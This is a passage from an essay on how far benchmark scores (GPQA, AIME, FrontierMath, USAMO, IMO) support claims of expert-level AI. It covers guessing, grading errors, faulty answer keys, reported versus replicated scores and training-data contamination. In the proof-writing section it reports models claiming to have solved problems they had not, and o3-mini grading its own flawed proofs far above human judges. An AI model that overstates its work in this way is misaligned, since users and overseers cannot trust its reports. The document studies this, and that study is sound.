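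Even after defining a concept correctly, models failed 40% of generation tasks and 40% of editing tasks on average. They got about 27% of the classification questions wrong, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The study reports this classification rate as 0.55 because it uses a scale where 1 means no better than guessing. Results varied widely between models. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed 23% of the generation tasks, while Qwen2-VL failed 62%.

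The researchers also tested whether models were consistent. Each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged it in a separate conversation. On a scale from 0 (no contradictions) to 1 (no better than chance), GPT-4o scored 0.64, but the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.03 and 0.04. The study's conclusion that models hold conflicting ideas of the same concept therefore fits some models much better than others. Another test used questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark. When a model answered one correctly, it wrote related questions, answered them and graded the answers. About 31% of the grades were wrong, and o3-mini did slightly worse than average.

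Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated two objections. The first is that a correct definition is not enough to count as a keystone, since a teacher would also want to see a student use the concept. When the researchers also required several correct classifications, performance on further questions improved only modestly. The second is that people might fail the tasks too. The researchers replied with examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make, but these cannot show what share of the tasks people would have failed. That share matters because students can also recite definitions they cannot apply.

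The newest models tested, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were released in January 2025, so the study's percentages don't describe the models of late 2026. The theory of why exams work for people doesn't depend on those percentages, and anyone can repeat the experiment on a current model.

### Is solving problems enough?

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration published by Tao (2026), one of the signatories. They accepted that AI could now solve major open problems in many fields of mathematics, but objected to companies using such problems as a benchmark, because solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding and insight.

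The proxy used to work well because a person who solved a famous problem had almost certainly found a new idea, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until, ideally, students could learn it from a textbook. The medallists complained that AI solutions often arrive in a rush, without a proper write-up or a clear account of the new methods. Their reasoning resembles Mancoridis and colleagues' theory of exams, since in both cases a result is good evidence of understanding only because of the way people reach it. But the medallists were mainly worried about what mathematicians would understand, so their declaration is not evidence that a model fails to understand its own proofs.

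Some of the insight may come before there is anything to prove. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis recalls that once he had conceived of one of his theorems, he knew it was true and that the proof would be straightforward. The hard part was sensing that something like it should exist and finding the definitions that made it easy to state.

Not all leading mathematicians agree that understanding is the main goal. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, describes a spectrum from mathematicians who solve problems in order to understand to those who value understanding because it helps them solve problems. He thinks mathematics has benefited from having both. He does agree that people learn from working on a problem even if they fail. When he was about eleven, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and discovered a pattern in the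 differences between successive powers, which later helped him understand polynomials.

A more radical view is that reliable performance is all "understanding" can usefully mean. Nobody can look inside another person's mind, so teachers judge students' understanding by what they can do. If a model answered new questions correctly, used concepts consistently and explained them well, refusing to call this understanding would not help anyone predict what it could do next.

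Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, comes close to this view in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". Mathematicians routinely use theorems they don't fully understand, and some human proofs run to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. He therefore sees machine-generated proofs that have been formally checked by computer as an addition to mathematicians' tools. In the other response, the postdoctoral researcher M. Levent Doğan agrees with the medallists about understanding but argues that mathematicians were confusing publishing papers with the goal of understanding before AI arrived, since universities have long rewarded them for the number of papers they publish.

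The performance view is hard to refute, but it doesn't justify a claim that rests on one exam. Performance is reliable only if it holds up across the many tasks where a concept matters, and an exam contains few of them. Even someone who doesn't care how a model works inside needs evidence of how it performs on the others.

### The argument from a score to expertise

A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers wanted to test traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024) divides measurement into four levels: a broad concept, an explicit definition of it, an instrument such as a benchmark, and the individual measurements. The paper argues that AI researchers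 and practitioners often go straight from the broad concept to the instrument. Google's claim of "PhD-level reasoning" for Gemini 3 is an example. Fortnow's proposal supplies a definition, but that definition calls for a different test.

The argument from a benchmark score to an expert-level claim needs four premises:

1. The score is correct: the answer key is right, and the marking procedure records the model's answers properly.
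2. The model did not gain its score through exposure to the answers.
3. The comparison with human experts is fair.
4. Success on the test goes with the rest of what experts can do.

From these it follows that the model performs at the level of an expert.

Premises 1 to 3 support the claim that a model does as well as PhDs on questions of a certain kind. A claim about the rest of a PhD's work also needs premise 4, and a claim about every field needs premise 4 to hold in every field. If a premise is false, the conclusion may still be true, but it needs other support, such as the model's results on real research problems.

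Specialists in educational testing divide the argument in a similar way. *Framing, Judging, Steering* (2026), a paper on teaching students to reason with AI, follows a scheme with separate steps for showing that an instrument scores consistently, that its scores reflect an ability that transfers, and that they can support decisions. It claims early evidence of consistent scoring but leaves transfer to later studies. Premise 4 is also a claim about transfer.

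We have good reasons to accept premise 4 when the test-taker is a person. Someone who can answer GPQA's physics questions has usually spent years studying physics, and those years probably included laboratory work, reading papers and arguing with supervisors about what to try next. The exam doesn't need to test these skills because people normally learn them in the same training. Another reason, given by one of Fortnow's readers, is that people can't remember large amounts of material without understanding it.

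A language model can learn from far more text than any person could read without ever running an experiment. It may therefore have a physicist's knowledge of physics without the judgement about experiments that usually accompanies it. But a model that has learned from thousands of research papers could also have picked up some of that judgement. The exam score alone isn't enough to tell which has happened, so researchers would have to test models on both the exam and work that requires judgement about experiments.

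### How well benchmarks measure what they name

Most benchmark designers provide only part of the evidence that such an argument needs. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They selected these from 46,114 articles by filtering with keywords and a language model, then having 29 experts review the remaining candidates.

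About 78% of the articles defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity, and an author's suggestion that the design captured users' intentions could count as evidence. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% of the articles used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

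Bean and colleagues use AIME to show how an exam written for people can give misleading results when models take it. Students sit AIME without calculators, so the questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model can handle larger numbers, though a model that can run code can easily do so. They also examine GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and judge it generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but they are less satisfied with its scores as evidence of general logical reasoning.

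The review leaves out benchmarks that AI companies released without publishing at these conferences, and most articles had only one main reviewer. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The exact percentages are therefore somewhat uncertain, but the overall pattern is clear enough.

In a September 2026 study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues looked at scores instead of documentation. They ran 53 models on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. They reasoned that two tests of the same ability should rank models similarly, while tests of different abilities should agree less. After removing eight benchmarks with saturation or formatting problems, they found that capability tests often didn't follow this pattern. Rankings on "reasoning" tests agreed with rankings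 on "knowledge" tests about as well as they agreed with one another.

The researchers checked this by predicting answers they had held back, first giving each model one ability estimate for a pair of benchmarks and then a separate estimate for each benchmark. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" were distinct, separate estimates should have helped more when a pair contained one benchmark of each kind. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, separate estimates improved prediction by 0.011 for such pairs and by 0.016 for pairs of two reasoning benchmarks. The method can detect a real difference, since separate estimates improved prediction by 0.062 when tests of whether models refuse harmful requests were paired with tests of whether they refuse harmless ones.

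In one analysis of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. A label such as "reasoning" is therefore a poor guide to how benchmarks differ.

Defenders of expert-level claims can find some support for premise 4 here, because models that do well on one capability test tend to do well on others. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that a single general ability may account for many of the scores. But they included only single-exchange tasks that a program can score, so their results show only that models that do well on some tests of this kind tend to do well on others. Rankings also don't measure absolute ability, so the model that ranks first of the 53 at choosing experiments could still choose them badly.

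### What people infer from an AI's answers

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise from one AI answer to another. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could change their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including mathematics, law and moral reasoning.

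For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates. The researchers therefore focused on pairs where a change was likely and trained a small language model to predict when it would happen. It predicted that people would change their minds more often after a wrong answer than after a right one (46% of the time versus 32%). A right answer could still mislead people badly. After seeing Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, calculate an economic quantity correctly, participants became more confident that it could solve a basic arithmetic problem, which it got wrong.

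Vafa and colleagues then compared eight models' answers with the expectations people were likely to form. GPT-4 matched expectations best for users who would rely on a model they thought more than 50% likely to be right, but worst for those who required 99% confidence. The researchers concluded that large models can create false confidence where mistakes have serious consequences. The evidence is weak, since the eight models' scores at the 99% level ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392. All eight models are now obsolete, and participants saw a single answer rather than a headline about a whole exam.

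Other experiments suggest why a comparison with PhDs might mislead people. *Human Learning about AI Performance* (2024) reports that when people had an incentive to predict accurately whether an AI would succeed at a task, they relied heavily on how hard the task would be for a human. If readers of the news do the same, they will assume that a "PhD-level" model can do anything easier than doctoral work, including the counting and school mathematics that Hassabis said chatbots still got wrong in 2025. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a person's behalf. On average, their predictions were much closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's.

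People can also underestimate AI. *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025) found that readers' ratings of the logic in a text depended mainly on their opinions about whether AI can reason, and much less on the writing itself. Most participants preferred the human-written texts. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which people became especially reluctant to use a forecasting algorithm after watching it work, even when it had beaten a human forecaster. In other research it describes, unreliable AI advice made people three times less accurate and twice as confident. The paper argues that experience does not fully correct either mistake, because people at work find it hard to learn what an AI system can do.

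## How the questions are asked and marked

Inferring expertise from a test score assumes that the score is correct. The form of the questions can give a model credit for knowledge it lacks. For example, a test-taker who knows nothing would still get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing. Marking errors can also raise or lower the score.

### Guessing and elimination

Suppose a test-taker knows the answers to a share *k* of a set of four-option questions and picks at random on the rest. On average they get a quarter of the rest right, so their expected score is

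score = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4

Someone who knows 60% of the answers on a four-option multiple-choice test and guesses the rest will score 70% on average (60% + 40%/4). Partial knowledge raises this further. If they can narrow half of the remaining questions down to two options, they will on average get half of those and a quarter of the others right, for a score of 75% (60% + 10% + 5%).

Solving the formula for *k*, the share of answers known, gives *k* = (4 × score − 1)/3. GPT-4's 39% on the main GPQA set in 2023 gives a *k* of only about 19%. Gemini 3 Pro's 91.9% on GPQA Diamond gives about 89%, so blind guessing explains very little of that score. But the formula assumes that every answer is either known or a blind guess, so it can't be used to work out how much of the 89% came from ruling out bad options.

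Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*. They pooled all 20 options from five GPQA questions on the same topic into one list and had the model assign an option to each question. A model that recognises the right answer should score as well as before, but one that usually finds it by discarding three weak options now has many more to discard, including correct answers to the other questions. Pooling also cuts the chance of guessing all five answers correctly from 1 in 1,024 (4⁵) to about 1 in 1.9 million (20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16).

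All eleven models that took the pooled GPQA questions lost accuracy. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strongest, fell from 88.7% to 81.2%, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell from 65.5% to 50.8%. To test whether the longer list of options was confusing the models, the researchers kept the list just as long on a reading test but replaced the wrong options with correct answers from unrelated groups. Every model then did at least as well as on ordinary multiple choice, which suggests that plausible alternatives caused the losses. However, the researchers had switched off or minimised the models' step-by-step reasoning, and a model that works out an answer before comparing the options may depend less on elimination.

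### Taking the options away

Researchers can also remove the options and have the model answer in its own words. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) did this with GPQA Diamond in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. They had a second model compare each reply with the reference answer, which they call answer matching. They also graded hundreds of replies by hand and found that recent models' grades agreed with people's about as closely as two people's grades agreed with each other.

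Many multiple-choice questions are too vague to answer without their options. Two annotators judged that only 126 of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions were specific enough and had a single right answer. Removing the options from those 126 lowered accuracy by more than 20% across the models, and the best models scored 60% without them. Meta's Llama 4 Scout also dropped sharply in the GPQA ranking, while some of OpenAI's smaller chat models rose.

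Newer models also lose accuracy without answer options. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Josef Chen (2026) gave 18 models GPQA Diamond questions without the options, and a panel of five AI judges marked the replies by majority vote. For the eleven models also tested with options, average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%. The best score fell from 91% to 77%. On 10 of the 79 questions that every model answered, all 18 were wrong, which almost never happened when models could see the options. But Chen does not describe removing questions that need their options, so some of these failures may come from questions that nobody could have answered without them.

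The drop can be larger in medicine. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports that twelve models scored 31.3 percentage points lower on average when they answered 2,576 medical exam questions without seeing the answer choices. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Luna, kept its lead, but its score also fell sharply.

The lower scores are more relevant to a company's claim of "PhD-level" help, because in the work it describes nobody supplies a short list containing the right answer. This doesn't mean that the original scores were false. The PhDs who took GPQA saw the same four options as the models, and a chemist, too, will recognise some answers that she could not have produced unaided. Options can also include information that the question needs, such as how precise an answer should be.

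A model can beat guessing on some multiple-choice tests without seeing the questions. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the right answer from the options alone. It scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 34% on SuperGPQA, a later graduate-level set with ten options, where guessing gives 10%. The right answer often differs from the wrong ones in ways unrelated to the subject, especially when a language model helped to write the wrong ones. GPQA's makers took explicit measures against such clues.

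Models can find some of these clues without special training. According to *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025), GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, a test of school science, when shown only the answer options. That doesn't prove that a model relies on such clues when it can also read the question. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) gives more direct evidence. It covers 27 models on 15 benchmarks and finds that multiple-choice scores were a good guide to a model's other performance only if the model reasoned before seeing the options. The usual GPQA prompts show the question and the options together.

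### Final answers and proofs

AIME and FrontierMath mostly avoid these problems by having no options, but they mark only the final answer. In mathematics that can leave out most of the work. Problem 5 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a proof contest for which students qualify through AIME, asks for all positive integers *k* such that

(1/(*n* + 1)) × [C(*n*, 0)*ᵏ* + C(*n*, 1)*ᵏ* + … + C(*n*, *n*)*ᵏ*]

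is a whole number for every positive integer *n*. Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* things from *n*. When *n* is 2, the expression is (1 + 2*ᵏ* + 1)/3, which is a whole number only if *k* is even. That rules out every odd *k* in one line. Trying a few more values of *n* suggests that every even *k* works, and this is the correct answer. Someone who stops there would get full credit on a final-answer test, but has not begun the hard part, which is to prove that an even *k* works for every *n*.

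In spring 2025, leading models did about as well as top students in contests that require only numerical answers, but they were much worse at writing proofs. For *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave eleven reasoning models the six USAMO problems, starting within hours of the problems' release. Each model tried every problem four times. Two judges for each problem marked the proofs out of 7. The judges were former members of national olympiad teams or people who had reached the last stage of team selection. The best model, an updated version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42. Seven of the eleven averaged 2 points or less, and only one of those seven models' 168 solutions earned full marks.

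The judges recorded the first serious error in each failed proof. Flawed logic was the most common error, and models often dismissed a crucial step as "trivial". The models also asserted that patterns in small cases held in general, a habit that can earn marks on a test that checks only the final answer. They almost always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas students who fail usually know they have.

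That result is now out of date. Epoch AI's *We Didn’t Learn Much from the IMO* (2025) notes that o3-mini, one of the models that did badly, already seemed to have much of what it needed to solve these problems, so small improvements might be enough. By July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, a model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first AI to get a perfect score, according to Richard Chen's *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026).

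Publicly available models have made similar progress. Enterprise DNA (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 95.24% (40 of 42 points) on the 2026 USAMO in a test by MathArena, an evaluation platform at ETH Zurich. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes tests on the 2026 IMO problems in which a complete proof earned 7 points and a proof missing any essential step earned 0. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems. None of the less advanced models solved Problem 3 in 18 attempts.

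Proofs are harder to mark than numerical answers, and AI systems often do the marking. MathArena used a jury of three AI models for the 2026 USAMO. In the 2025 study, o3-mini gave its own proofs an average of 19.5 points, while human judges gave them 0.9. AI graders have improved since then, but they still miss flaws. When NVIDIA's Nemotron system officially took part in the 2026 IMO, AI graders credited its proofs for Problems 3 and 6, but *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that the official graders gave each proof one point. The system's official total of 30 was still one point above the gold-medal cutoff.

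Human marks also have some uncertainty. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in 48 solutions to the 2025 USAMO problems and had two experts grade each one. The experts gave exactly the same mark 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time. None of the 20 AI models tested matched that agreement. The errors were deliberately subtle, so these solutions were harder to grade than typical work, but the results are still a reason to trust official IMO marks more than an AI jury's 95.24%. Doubts about human and AI marking don't justify the old objection that models can find answers but can't prove them, at least for olympiad problems, though research-level proofs are a separate matter.

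### What closed questions leave out

Even with an olympiad problem, someone has already done much of the solver's work by choosing a problem worth solving, checking that a solution exists and including the necessary information. The writer of a closed-ended question has also decided what will count as success.

In the GPQA-style item about two quantum states, the test-taker is given the lifetimes and must choose which energy gap an experimenter could resolve. In a laboratory, a physicist would first have to decide that the gap was worth measuring, then design the measurement, judge whether the reported lifetimes were reliable and decide what to do if the result made no sense. If the question contained a mistake, her most useful reply would be to point it out. A test that scores only the choice of A, B, C or D gives no credit for any of this work.

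To test one small part of what is missing, Eltahir and colleagues deleted the correct answers to some questions from the pooled list and told the models they could answer "none". Gemini 3.8 Flash still chose an option for 38% of the GPQA questions whose answer had been deleted. On the reading test, it did so for 17% of such questions, while seven of the eight open-weight models (which anyone can download) did so for at least 87%.

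Exams usually include a right answer among the choices, and test-takers learn to expect one, which explains part of this failure. When the researchers returned to ordinary multiple choice on the reading test and listed "none of these" as an option, every model gave fewer false answers. But ten of the eleven also rejected more questions that did have an answer. The experiment tested no people, so it can't show whether PhDs would have noticed the missing answers more often than the models did.

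### One attempt or many

Even with a correct answer key, a model's score depends on which of its answers the marker counts. OpenAI reported that o1 scored 74% on the 2024 AIME exams with a single attempt per problem, 83% with the consensus of 64 answers, and 93% when a scoring function chose among 1,000 answers.

Consensus helps when a model is right more often than it makes any particular mistake. Suppose it solves a problem 40% of the time and gives no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time. A single attempt earns 0.4 points on average, but the most common of 64 answers will almost certainly be right. If the model instead gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 50% of the time, consensus lowers its average score from 0.3 to nearly 0.

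AIME has 1,000 possible answers, so wrong answers can be spread across many values. A GPQA question has only three wrong options, which may be one reason consensus raised o1's GPQA score by less than a point. In biology it lowered the score from 69.2% to 68.4%.

Choosing among 1,000 answers can work even when the right one is rare, as long as it appears at least once and the scoring function selects it. The resulting 93% fairly measures what o1 could do with that function and 1,000 answers per question, but a user shouldn't expect the same accuracy from asking once.

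### How precise a score is

A benchmark is a small sample of the questions its makers could have asked. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its score is approximately √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The range within 1.96 standard errors of the score is a 95% confidence interval. In about 95% of such tests, a range calculated this way would include the model's accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar questions.

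Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.9% on 198 questions, which gives a standard error of √(0.919 × 0.081/198), or 1.94 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 3.8 points either way, from about 88% to 96%. A model that scores 93% on the same test is not clearly better.

AIME is much shorter, and a score of 95% on 30 problems has a margin of about 7.8 points. That puts the top of the range at nearly 103%, which is impossible, because the approximation works poorly near 100%. The Wilson interval, an alternative formula that stays within the possible range, gives about 81% to 99%. For a perfect score, the simple formula wrongly gives a margin of zero, even though a model that solves 90% of such problems in the long run would get all 30 right about 4% of the time.

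Averaging the results of several runs reduces the effect of luck in the model's answers, but not the sampling error from having only 30 problems. Anyone who only wants to know how a model does on those exact 30 problems can ignore that sampling error.

Scores also vary somewhat with the testing procedure. Epoch AI compared four public programs for running GPQA Diamond and found that each used a different prompt or different settings. When it tried various prompts and settings on one of OpenAI's open-weight models, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, those differences were not statistically significant.

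Software failures can distort scores far more. *The Metanym Game* (2026) describes a run in which Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 82 out of 198 (41%) on GPQA Diamond. The program limited the length of replies and marked 103 of them wrong because it could not find an answer in them, mostly because the limit had cut them off. Of the 95 readable replies, 86% were correct. The same model later came first on Vals AI's list with 95.45%. Such failures make a model look worse than it is, so companies have a strong incentive to find and fix them in their own tests. Outside testers may have less time and money to do so.

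### Wrong answer keys

Experts also make mistakes when they write questions. The best-documented case is FrontierMath, where Epoch AI announced in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the review's results, Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of the problems.

The errors were about as common in Tier 4, which has the hardest problems, as in the other tiers. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the June update corrected 123 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and removed 5. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. These figures include faulty problem statements as well as wrong answers.

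Errors like these usually lower a strong model's score, because the marker compares the model's correct answer with a wrong one. If a third of the old problems had fatal errors, even a flawless mathematician would have scored only about 67%. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a news summary that quotes Epoch AI's posts, reports that the corrections raised scores across the board and left the order of the models much the same. Faulty answer keys are therefore weak evidence that companies exaggerated their results on FrontierMath. They do make earlier scores hard to interpret, because a reader could not tell a model's mistakes from errors in the test.

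Smaller corrections can also matter when a test is short. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records two from January 2026, each affecting a problem worth about two percentage points. For one problem, the marking program had an error, and re-marking the stored answers gave credit to GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2. For the other, the problem statement was wrong. Epoch AI corrected it and gave the problem again to every model that had scored above 10% on the tier, and only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it.

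The main published challenge to the answer key of Humanity's Last Exam is FutureHouse's estimate that 29% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions are wrong. If that rate held for all the chemistry, biology and medicine questions, which make up 18% of the exam, about 5% of the exam's answers would be wrong, or roughly 130. The total could be higher, because FutureHouse didn't check mathematics, the largest subject. Errors in 5% of the answers can explain only a small part of what a model missed if it scored below 60%, as the leading models did in September 2026, but they will matter more as scores approach 90%.

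The evidence for GPQA Diamond is thinner. Its lead author estimated that 74% to 100% of the questions are sound, based on how often experts agreed with the question writers. Chandak and colleagues' two annotators looked at each question and its reference answer, but they were checking whether the question worked without options, not whether the answer was true. The 72 questions they left out may still be sound as multiple-choice questions.

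### Checking the companies' figures

A company that runs its own tests could choose a procedure that favors its model or report only the best of several runs. Epoch AI looked for signs of this by running GPQA Diamond itself on one leading model from each of eight developers. The table compares its results with the published ones.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference (points) |
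|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic exaggeration is rare. It noted that developers could have raised their scores by reporting a consensus of many answers, but found no evidence that any had.

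This is good evidence in the companies' favour, with some limits. The standard errors on Epoch AI's scores were between 2.0 and 3.2 points, so the comparison could detect an error in a published score only if it was at least about four to six points. Six of the seven scores that developers reported themselves were higher than Epoch AI's, and the seven averaged 1.1 points higher. Chance could easily produce that pattern, but so could a slight tendency to report good runs. The Mistral figure came from another tester, whose results the company endorsed. Readers can generally take the GPQA percentages behind claims of "PhD-level" ability as honest reports of how the models did, whatever is wrong with the claims themselves.

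GPQA Diamond is easy to repeat because its questions are public and the model needs no tools. Scores are harder to reproduce when a model can run programs and work for a long time, because they depend partly on the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its attempts. Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold alone changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* describes a larger difference on the 2026 IMO, where GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, scored 20.7 points in its developer's own software and 32.0 in AutoFyn.

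The best-known disagreement of this kind is over FrontierMath. In early 2025 OpenAI reported that o3-mini, with high reasoning effort and a Python tool, had solved more than 32% of the problems on the first attempt. Epoch AI got 11%. Sampling error can't explain the gap, since the margins of error are about 7 points for OpenAI's result and 4 for Epoch AI's.

Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful scaffold or more computing time, or that the two sets of problems might differ. OpenAI's set had 180 problems and Epoch AI's had 290. The difference in problems is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Epoch AI's 11% amounts to about 32 solved problems. If its set included all of OpenAI's, o3-mini solved at most about 32 of those 180 in Epoch AI's test, or 18%.

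More computing time probably accounts for much of the rest. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said that OpenAI's runs used drastically longer reasoning than the public version of o3-mini allowed, and that the model used it well to catch its own mistakes. If so, both scores could be correct. OpenAI's score would show what o3-mini could do with resources that customers could not buy, and 11% would be the better guide to the product they could use.

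## Whether the model had seen the questions before

A correctly marked, honestly reported score can still be poor evidence of ability if the model saw the questions or their answers before responding. Researchers call this contamination, and it can happen in training or while the model is taking the test. It is often unintentional, because developers train models on enormous collections of web text, and many websites copy popular tests along with their answers.

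### Fair and unfair preparation

Most people have clear views on how a student is allowed to prepare for an exam, so the table lists five ways a model can encounter test material and what a student would have to do to get the same help.

| What the model meets | What a student would have done | Fair? |
|---|---|---|
| The exact test questions, in training | Seen the exam paper in advance | No |
| Reworded test questions, in training | Seen a paraphrase of the exam paper | No |
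| An old problem that resembles a "new" one | Happened to practise a similar problem | Yes |
| Many practice questions in the style of the test | Worked through past papers | Yes, but the mark shows less about other work |
| The answers, through a web search during the test | Looked them up on a phone in the exam room | No |

The first problem of AIME 2025, the school mathematics contest, closely resembles an older question online. It asks for the sum of all number bases *b* above 9 in which the numeral 17 divides the numeral 97. In base *b*, these numerals stand for *b* + 7 and 9*b* + 7. A question on the website Quora asks in which bases *b* + 7 divides 9*b* + 7, which is the same problem with the first step done. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) found similar versions of eight of the 30 AIME 2025 problems online, mostly the easier ones.

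Examiners expect students to practise on past papers, and students usually learn some of the subject that way. Examiners also write a new paper each year. If a school reused last year's paper, a student who had practised on it would get too high a mark without having done anything wrong. AIME scores in company announcements can be too high for the same reason. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had scored 94.6% on AIME 2025, whose problems had been public since February. That doesn't show that GPT-5 had trained on them. Training on old contest problems is ordinary study, but a company shouldn't then present a score on those problems as a measure of what the model can do with new ones.

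A high score after practice on test-style questions is also weaker evidence of broader skill in a model than in a person. A company can train a model on far more practice questions than any student could attempt, so the model may become very good at one kind of exam without gaining the other skills a student would pick up. Companies can also tune a model to a test without training on it, by building several versions and releasing the one that scores best. Balunovic and colleagues count this as contamination too.

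### The GPQA questions in Soofi S's training data

A case from July 2026 shows how reworded test questions can end up in training data by accident. Soofi S is a German and English language model made by a consortium of German research institutes, universities and companies. According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), Soofi S originally scored 9.6 points higher than Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano on GPQA Diamond, a lead of about 19 questions. The two models have the same architecture, so the consortium credited such gains to its choice of training data.

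Elie Bakouch examined that data and found lightly reworded GPQA Diamond questions in it. According to Bakouch, the model had trained on them for ten passes, and they accounted for about 70% of its reported lead. By July 24, eleven days after The Decoder first covered the model, the consortium had confirmed that the data contained the reworded questions. Its revised report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026), credits the discovery to community members who had inspected the published dataset.

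The rewordings were in a collection called QA-base, which the consortium had meant to build from the practice questions of 25 benchmarks. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, benchmarks are often split into parts, with the practice questions labelled "train". GPQA has no practice questions, but its whole test carries the site's default label, which is also "train". The consortium's software selected material by label, so QA-base ended up with reworded GPQA questions in English and machine-translated German. Three other tests got in through the same kind of mistake, but the consortium had not reported scores on those.

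Nobody noticed the rewordings during training. While the model trained on the material that included QA-base, its GPQA Diamond score rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, a gain of about 22 questions. This didn't stand out because its score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose by 18.3 points under the same monitoring. Some of the GPQA gain was probably genuine learning. Droste and colleagues don't estimate how much, and a firm answer would require training the model again without the rewordings.

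In their reply, Droste and colleagues expressed regret, accepted responsibility and described the misleading label as "an explanation of the failure mode, not as an excuse". They withdrew the GPQA scores, released a corrected dataset and recalculated the average scores of all 16 models they had compared. They report that the other rankings did not change.

The Decoder reports that project members also defended the model, saying that the affected material was a tiny fraction of the training data and that a check by the company ellamind, using withheld test questions, had confirmed the results. Neither point is very strong. Ellamind belongs to the consortium, so its check was not independent, and even a small amount of test material can have a noticeable effect. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* describes models trained on web text mixed with copies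 of MATH, a set of mathematics problems. According to the researchers' projections, one copy was enough to bring prediction error below the level that training on the clean text could ever reach. More copies raised performance further, while extra training on fresh text reduced the effect.

Nicolas Flores-Herr of Fraunhofer IAIS argued, with good reason, that the episode showed the value of openness. According to the Soofi Project's *Soofi S Base*, the model's page on Hugging Face, about 99% of the training material is publicly obtainable. The data was more open than the model, which the page describes as a closed beta for selected partners. Most leading developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders could not have made the same discovery about their models. The lack of similar cases at those companies is therefore little evidence that their data is cleaner.

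### Why text filters miss rewordings

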